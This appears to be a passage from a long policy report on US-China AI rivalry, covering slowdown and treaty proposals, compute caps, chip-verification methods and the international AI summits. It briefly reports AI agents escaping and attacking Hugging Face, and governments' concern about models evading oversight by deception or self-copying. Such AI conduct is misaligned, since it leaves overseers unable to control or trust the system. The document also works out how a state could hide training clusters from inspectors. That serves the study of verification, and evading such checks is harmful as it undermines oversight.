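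China's influence on companies' safety rules is probably indirect. Politicians use the race with China to argue against federal regulation, and without regulation a careful company can't be sure that its competitors will be careful too. Anthropic gave almost this explanation in February 2026, when it wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and that safety had made little progress in Washington. The explanation is plausible, but Congress might not have regulated AI even without the race. It has failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, for reasons that have little to do with China.

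OpenAI's exception may provide better evidence, since the company has promised to publicly acknowledge any change it makes because of a competitor. If it weakened a safeguard and named a Chinese model as the reason, that would be direct evidence that competition from China had made an American company less careful.

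## Proposals to slow, stop or deter the race, and whether they could be checked

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because its competitors might not pause too. Several proposals would address that problem by having companies or governments act together. They range from a promise to report accidents to a threat to attack data centres. More demanding proposals require each government to know more about what the other is doing.

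### Reporting accidents and testing models together

The least demanding proposals would not limit the speed of AI development. Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* suggests a permanent dialogue between senior officials, who would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland. The two governments would warn each other of AI incidents, hold technical exchanges and agree on common terms and measurements. They would start with dangers that neither country can protect itself from alone, such as a biological catastrophe or an accidental nuclear escalation. Neither would have to trust the other much or give up a technological advantage.

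The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) also proposes independent tests of dangerous capabilities and a path from voluntary pledges to binding rules. It puts America's share of the world's AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%, so an agreement between the two would cover about 90%.

Bishop doubts that even this much is politically possible. Governments also have reasons to report late or not at all. A government that admits its AI agents have escaped reveals a weakness, and detailed results from a hacking test could show a rival which attacks work. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 has the same limitation, and its warnings would arrive only after something had gone wrong. But such a channel requires little of either government and could stop one from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

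### Slowing down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical means or the institutions to slow development across the whole frontier (text in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

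A week after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes what such preparation might involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues would have the government define in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading existing AI more widely. The researchers aren't sure that a slowdown would do more good than harm, so they mainly recommend steps that would be worthwhile anyway, such as developing verification technology.

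Dario Amodei was less tentative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models, because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
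- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The level just below a pause is a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei called an agreement on a pause "unlikely". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation that would include such a speed limit, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

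An old objection to slowing down is that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI would also slow safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists this among the arguments for racing. Amodei thinks it was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own. But he argues that today's models give researchers so much to study that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Gan's estimate of the benefit of delay depends on the same assumption, which nobody has tested.

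Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the AI industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reason for governments to set the limits, which Amodei partly accepts in his November proposals for legislation.

It is harder to see why China would join. Amodei wants tighter chip controls along with the slowdown, and according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to curb China's AI. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting,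 but a shortage of chips does not. Yet Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China. Fewer chips might still make a sprint fail, and that may be his only aim in restricting them.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to all these proposals is that only the United States would slow down. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a pacing agreement with China, so in practice it would slow "exactly one country: ours".

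How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, which would leave a gap close to the seven months that Epoch AI measures.

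By these figures, each doubling of computing power is worth roughly three and a quarter months, since sixteen is four doublings. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose about three months of their lead. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose about six and a half months, nearly all of the measured lead, though Chinese developers would then have less to copy.

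ChinaTalk also considers a rule requiring American companies to spend six months safety-testing each new model before release. Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from new American models, so the true gap might not shrink. But the rule would not slow the growth of AI's abilities inside the companies, where the incidents of 2026 began.

The evidence for this is thin and comes mainly from a few experiments with distillation. The argument also covers only a single reduction in computing power, and a continuing slowdown would shrink the American lead further. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while China somehow kept its present pace with little to copy, the United States would lose six months of its seven-month lead. Dossier's objection is therefore wrong about a short or modest slowdown, but it becomes stronger the longer the United States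 slows down alone.

### A treaty to cap or halt training

Amodei's plan would delay superintelligence but still allow companies to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports doing so. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The one-sentence statement leaves open how anyone would enforce the ban.

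The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence for two decades, drafted an agreement that tries to answer that question. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and forbid dangerous AI research, while people kept using today's AI. The main limit is a cap on the number of calculations in a training run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare it with the caps proposed by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre:

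| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ |

By Epoch AI's estimates, MIRI's cap would have forbidden the training of both GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, whereas a cap of 10²⁷ would have allowed a training run 15 times as large as GPT-5's.

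MIRI's draft would also require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which fit in two servers. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach MIRI's cap, so the rule leaves a wide margin of safety. But it would bring many universities and ordinary businesses under international monitoring, which they would probably resist.

Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, calls a treaty a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he predicts that the two presidents will make a deal directly after an AI disaster with a large death toll, and says nobody yet has the technology to verify such a deal confidently. The Senate is a smaller obstacle than he suggests, because SALT I's limits on missile launchers took effect after ordinary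 majorities in both houses of Congress approved them, without the two-thirds of senators that a treaty needs. His point about verification is more serious, because a deal made in a hurry would have to rely on methods that already existed.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence that would not require rival states to sign an agreement. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the United States and China are already roughly in this position, and they recommend making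 the threats clearer and building data centres away from cities.

A policy of sabotage could suit China better than the United States, because the country that is behind has more reason to stop the leader. Unlike a treaty, it can work between governments that do not trust each other at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. But they also count preventive war among the main dangers of a race, and a policy of bombing data centres is close to a commitment to start such a war.

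Deterrence also requires each side to know when the other has crossed a agreed limit. Soviet leaders could tell whether the United States had launched a missile, but a Chinese official looking at an American data centre could not tell whether it was training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. China might start a war by attacking a data centre that was only running a chatbot, or wait for certainty and act too late. The threat of attack would also encourage both countries to hide their data centres and bury them underground, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

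American advocates of deterrence may not want to be clear in public either. When Shapira asked whether the United States should have bombs ready for data centres that "go rogue", Jeremie Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said". A vague threat can deter, but it is more likely than a clear one to lead to a miscalculation.

### What inspectors could count

Whether the two governments choose a treaty or mutual threats, each needs to see what the other is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this monitoring into three tasks: tracking new chips, making sure that known data centres comply with the rules, and finding undeclared chips.

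New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to a data centre. But China is building its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

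There are several ways to check a known data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates methods for confirming where chips are, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews physical inspections. For hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assess spies, whistleblowers and electricity use. The main methods compare as follows:

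| Method | What it could find | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Chips at known sites | Usable now | Much of what is in the building |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Chips at known sites | Fairly well established | Somewhat less |
| Timing a chip's replies | A chip that has left its declared location | New | Very little |
| Satellite images | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Usable now | The outside of buildings |
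| Electricity records | Sites with a large, steady demand | Usable if power companies cooperate | Customers' electricity use |
| Spies and whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Usable within a year | Whatever the person knows |

A chip's response time puts a limit on how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a trusted computer within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in Beijing, but it cannot show what the chip is being used for.

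Checking what chips are doing is harder. In one method, the developer saves copies of a model at regular intervals during training. An inspector then chooses two consecutive copies and reruns the training between them to check that the result matches. *How to Catch a GPU* also covers controls built into chips, such as a licence that the owner must keep renewing to keep the chip working. Such licences would give great power to whoever issued them. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, so they would be unlikely to accept such a control from an American company.

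*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. A cluster that serves customers should send out a steady stream of answers, while one training a model could run for weeks and send out very little. The method produces evidence for inspectors to analyse, but it does not help find undeclared clusters.

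The more an inspector can see of what the chips are doing, the more secrets the developer risks. An inspector who only counts chips learns the data centre's size and how the chips are connected. Repeating part of a training run requires the model, its training data and the developer's methods, and a government that obtained these could save months of work. Cryptographic proofs could confirm what the chips had done while revealing less, but researchers have not finished developing them. The strictest audits, which combine surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible, according to Brundage and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. With the inspections available now, governments could learn how many chips a site has, but much less about how its owner uses them.

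### Hiding 10,000 chips

If the United States and China banned training runs of more than 10²⁵ calculations, either could reach that limit in about 29 days with 10,000 H100 chips it had secretly set aside. An H100 can do almost 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit calculations per second, and developers typically get about 40% of that during training, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Together the chips would do 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and reach the limit in 2.5 million seconds.

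They would draw roughly 14 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts a chip, and a modest allowance for cooling brings this to 1.4. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 megawatts for 10,000 chips. A cheat could also use more chips or fewer:

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days |
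| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 9½ months |
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | 8 years |

A satellite would probably spot a site with 10,000 chips if its owner did not disguise it. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but their large cooling equipment would stand out, because only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites would be harder to spot because 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

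A government that wanted to hide 10,000 chips could put them in a chemical works or a paper mill, where heavy cooling and electricity use would not look unusual. A power company would notice the site's constant demand for 14 megawatts but could not tell what it was for. Between 335 and 1,325 known data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, as do many factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 100,000 chips could escape detection if its owner worked to hide it, though this would be difficult.

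Chip records would help to find a secret cluster of 10,000 chips only if they were almost complete. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it has identified data centres holding only 15% of the total. A register that listed 99.9% of these chips would still miss about 20,000, enough for two such clusters.

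People may be the best source of information. Building a secret data centre takes much longer than the 29 days of training and involves builders, electricians, engineers and suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining suppliers' records, news reports and social media posts with inspections of suspicious sites. Whistleblowers are probably easier to find in the United States than in China, where they would face much harsher punishment. An agreement that relied on them would therefore expose American cheating more reliably than Chinese cheating, and American politicians would surely point this out.

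Cheating at a declared site might be simpler than building a secret one. The operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could break the cap in three days while claiming to serve customers. Inspectors who visited once a month would miss this, because they would still find the right number of chips in the right place. They would need a continuous record of what the chips did, and methods for producing one are much less ready than methods for counting chips.

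A cheat could also divide the work among ten 1,000-chip sites, each too small to recognise in satellite images. Splitting a training run this way wastes some time because the sites have to keep exchanging results, but Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at it.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

A cap on calculations becomes weaker as developers learn to do more with each one. If better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations today would need a ninth as many in two years. About 1,100 chips could then train it in 29 days, using 1.6 megawatts. Chips are also becoming about 1.6 times as efficient each year, according to Scher and Thiergart, so new chips would need only about 0.6 megawatts. Satellites could find such a project in the first year of a treaty, but by the third year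 it would look like an ordinary office building.

Developers who obeyed the treaty would benefit too. A legal run of 10²⁵ calculations would by then be worth 9 × 10²⁵ of today's, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The cap would therefore delay each level of ability by a few years at most, unless the governments kept lowering it. A lower cap would give inspectors far more buildings to check. The world may have 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 megawatts.

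The other option is to restrict research that improves algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review large training runs for unfamiliar methods and check the training data. This could catch a country that did forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then used the results in a large declared one, but not a country that did both in secret. A limit on research is also much harder to define than a limit on the number of calculations, and it would affect thousands of scientists who do not want to build superintelligence.

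### What feasibility studies cannot settle

Researchers can work out how much power 10,000 chips need, or the smallest cooling unit a satellite can recognise, without any government's permission. Their results rule out some bad ideas, such as a treaty that depends on satellites finding a site with 100 chips. They also weaken the claim that nobody could verify any agreement with China, since large data centres are hard to hide.

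The technical results are less certain than they look. The 10-megawatt limit comes from one analysis that included only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out each measure successfully. They leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what either would do after catching the other cheating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls on-site inspection "currently deployable" because there is no technical obstacle to it, but governments can still refuse inspectors, as the Soviet Union did in 1963.

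*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using export controls to test verification methods. If the US government required sellers to confirm where their chips were, engineers would soon learn how often the checks failed and how smugglers got around them. That would be a good start, but companies that need American chips can't easily refuse such checks. Checks on China's government would need its consent, and it would want to inspect American sites in return.

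The two governments could test inspections on a small scale. Each might open one civilian data centre to the other's inspectors for a month, while a neutral referee secretly told the operator to run a forbidden computing job on some days. The inspectors would guess which days those were, and the results would show how often they caught cheating and how often they raised a false alarm. The referee could supply the jobs, so neither country would have to reveal a valuable model.

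The rate of false alarms matters because there are so many sites to check. If inspectors watched 1,000 large data centres and wrongly accused 1% of them each year, the two governments would face ten false accusations annually. They would need a way to resolve these quickly, or the agreement could collapse even though nobody had cheated.

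## The international AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Inspecting data centres would require an agreement between governments, and the United States and China have no such agreement on AI. The broadest attempt to bring governments together has been a series of summits, and both countries attended all four. The summits produced some promises by companies, a few new institutions, and declarations that governments can ignore because no court can enforce them. A company can also keep its promise to publish a safety policy without making its models any safer.

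| Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration by leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Signed |
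| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had said that his AI Safety Summit would be open to "like-minded" countries, but in September 2023 his government invited China, despite a row over alleged spying in Parliament. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not keep its people safe from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations, as Hughes (2023) reported in *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*. Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's party, urged him to reconsider and work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). In a letter quoted by the South China Morning Post, she wrote that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by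 anything agreed" at the summit.

The declaration required so little that China would have found it hard to break. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government (2023), the signatories resolved to identify risks they all cared about, to build "respective risk-based policies" and to support an international network of safety research. Each country could adapt its approach to its "national circumstances". The declaration set no limits on AI development and provided for no inspections or penalties. Its only dated plan was to meet again in 2024.

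The signatories did agree on what might go wrong. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident, and expressed particular concern about cyberattacks, biotechnology and the difficulty of keeping AI aligned with human intentions. China and the United States had not signed a joint text like this before. It is better evidence that they describe the risks in the same terms than that they agree on policy, but a negotiator who wants to discuss loss of control can at least cite a description of the problem that both governments have signed.

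Both countries also used the summit to promote their own plans. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an American AI safety institute, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Global Summit Calls for Working Together for AI Safety* (2023). President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety two days earlier. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, asked for more representation for developing countries, and his delegation promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

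The more practical agreement came on the second day, and China was not part of it. Ten countries, the EU and a group of leading developers agreed to cooperate on testing new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). All the companies were American or European. Wu's ministry later said that he had attended the meeting, though Britain had left him off its list of participants and out of the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) adds that the ministry declined to say why China did not back the testing agreement.

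The companies that did agree were slow to act. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four main developers had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute the promised access to unreleased models. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This is one of the clearest cases of a summit promise changing what companies did, although the testing came late and remained voluntary.

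Some of the about 150 participants at Bletchley wanted to go much further. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records suggestions that a model should be considered dangerous until its developer proved it safe, that governments should test models early in training, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at the next summits, but governments did not commit to any of them at Seoul, Paris or New Delhi.

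### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten countries and the EU that had made the testing agreement at Bletchley adopted the Seoul Declaration. Their leaders presented innovation, inclusivity and safety as equal goals. They also annexed a statement of intent to connect their safety institutes in a network. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement in full.

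Ministers from a larger group met the next day and described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and scientists to identify the level at which such risks would be too severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

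These thresholds could have been important, because a shared definition of "too dangerous" is a first step towards a shared limit. But the Paris statement contained no thresholds, and governments still have not agreed on any. The ministers had expressed only an "ambition" to develop proposals, so they did not break a promise.

China sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul, and they took part in the ministers' discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. The declaration refers to promoting "democratic values", which Chinese officials would be unlikely to endorse. The ministers' statement does not mention democracy, but it supports outside testing of models and gives a large role to safety institutes, which China did not yet have. China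 may also have been reluctant to join a process in which American allies had already settled the main points.

### Paris and New Delhi

In February 2025 France hosted the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, together with India. Its agenda included jobs, energy use, public services and investment, and President Macron announced €109 billion of private spending on AI in France. The final statement called for inclusive, sustainable, safe and open AI but imposed no obligations.

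The United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and warned that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, as Abiri recounts. Britain also refused, but its government objected that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

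China signed the summit's statement. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said at a side event that the governance of AI safety should rise above geopolitics, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). China gave up nothing by signing, and the American refusal made China look more cooperative, so the summit is weak evidence about which country would accept real limits.

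India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused it on spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. The United States and China both signed the New Delhi Declaration, which endorsed voluntary projects on access to AI, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that his country totally rejected global governance of AI, so the administration evidently did not think signing the declaration committed it to any.

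The companies' promises also changed. At Seoul they promised to say when a model would be too dangerous to build. At New Delhi several leading developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Better tests in languages such as Hindi or Swahili would help many people and might reveal safeguards that work only in English, but they would not restrain a race.

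This change came partly from inviting more countries. A country with no frontier developer can do little about training runs in California or Hangzhou, but it can try to get affordable AI for its schools and hospitals. Development had been on the agenda since Bletchley, where Britain and its partners announced an £80 million programme for AI in Africa, and by New Delhi it was the main subject. The change of government in Washington also contributed, because the Biden administration had supported the safety work that the Trump administration regarded as an obstacle.

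### The companies' Seoul commitments

Companies made the most specific promises at any of the summits. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining which risks would be intolerable. The UK government announced that, in the most extreme cases, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risk enough.

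Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added more Chinese companies on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. The summit was the deadline for publishing the frameworks. By then, most of the original sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to do at least part of what they had promised, according to The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies.

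More companies published frameworks during 2025. The research organisation METR keeps a list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and in December 2025 the twenty signatories stood as follows:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
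| Had published other AI policies | IBM, Samsung |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had kept the promise. But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) reports that Z.ai had published a framework and was putting it into practice. The institute relied partly on companies' survey answers, which may explain the disagreement. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so the commitments don't cover some of the Chinese developers that American officials worry about most.

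Of the twelve companies with frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published one before the Seoul summit, so any effect the summit had was probably greater on the other nine. Those nine may have acted partly because they expected laws to require a framework soon.

The published frameworks also have large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

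The companies could improve most easily in governance, which covers matters such as audits and who has the authority to stop a project. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that combined its competitors' best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, which other industries have used for decades and which a company can set up with money and management. On risk analysis, the combined best practices would have scored only 39%, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI.

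The frameworks also leave companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause in development. Several also judged their own risks relative to their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the whole industry. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, so outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had broken its own rules.

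These scores measure documents, so they would underrate a careful company with a vague framework and overrate a careless one with an excellent framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is also high for a young industry. But nobody can hold a company to a promise it has not clearly made, and most of the frameworks do not meet even the lower standard of making clear promises.

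Evidence about what companies do is harder to obtain. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded xAI's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own account. Eight months later the institute gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades for safety overall, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The two assessments of xAI are compatible because the overall grade covers much more than the framework, and a company can implement most of a weak framework and still be unsafe.

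The institute's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Those commitments bear on the central promise companies made at Seoul, not to build a model whose dangers they cannot contain. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, within a week of the New Delhi summit. The Seoul commitments gave no government or institution the power to decide whether a company had broken them, or to act if it had.

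Their most durable effect may be on the law. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have such frameworks. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give theirs to the EU's AI Office, according to Stelling and colleagues. Lawmakers were able to copy an idea that companies had already accepted and tried. These laws can make a company follow its own plan, but that does little to constrain the company if the plan is vague.

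### The safety institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and other countries soon followed. In their Seoul statement, governments said the institutes might share information about models' abilities and risks, monitor incidents, and develop tests together. A network of institutes and similar offices first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

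The institutes have since changed their names and some of their aims. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. At the end of 2025 the network also replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) describes the American change as a clear shift from safety to winning the race against China.

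That is a fair description of the administration's priorities, but the American institute kept testing models. In 2026, CAISI and Britain's institute jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the kind of work the Seoul statement was meant to encourage. Because such institutes have trained staff and their own tests, they can survive a change of government better than a declaration can.

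But the network has done little for relations between the United States and China, because China is not a member. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-backed institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes but has no formal place in the network. CAISI's reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models are useful, but Chinese officials could reasonably see CAISI as a competitor's testing service.

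If China became a member, other members would hesitate to share detailed results of hacking or biology tests with a rival. But the institutes could share methods without sharing those results. If an American and a Chinese laboratory ran the same test on the same open-weight model and compared scores, each would learn whether it could trust the other's measurements, and neither would reveal a secret. A later agreement that depended on tests for dangerous capabilities would need comparisons like this first.

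### The International AI Safety Report

China does take part in the other project that began at Bletchley, an independent report on what scientists know about the risks of frontier AI. The countries at the summit, including China and the United States, agreed to support it. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead the report, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023). Participating governments could each nominate someone to an advisory panel.

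Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report describes evidence and disagreements but does not recommend policies. People often compare it with the reports of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Bengio and his co-authors, by contrast, have the final say over their text, which lets them write more freely but means governments can disown the conclusions.

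China supported the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the United States declined to back it, although American scientists contributed to it. The American decision weakened the case for treating the report as a common starting point for the two governments, though it did not change the science.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) now also helps officials keep track of other promises. It cites both METR's work on safety frameworks and the evaluation by Stelling and her colleagues, so officials in any country can learn from one document how companies have treated their Seoul commitments. It is hard to show that the report has changed any government's policy. Its main value is probably that it gives officials who disagree about what to do a shared description of the danger.

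### Military AI and the United Nations

The AI summits left out military uses almost entirely. Governments have discussed those at separate conferences called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and there support from the two powers has shrunk each time:

| REAIM conference | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
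| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 60 countries endorsed the texts from the first two conferences, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the third. None of the texts was binding. The 2024 text called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle in a meeting with Biden. China's refusal to sign a multilateral text therefore does not reliably show what it would agree to directly with the United States.

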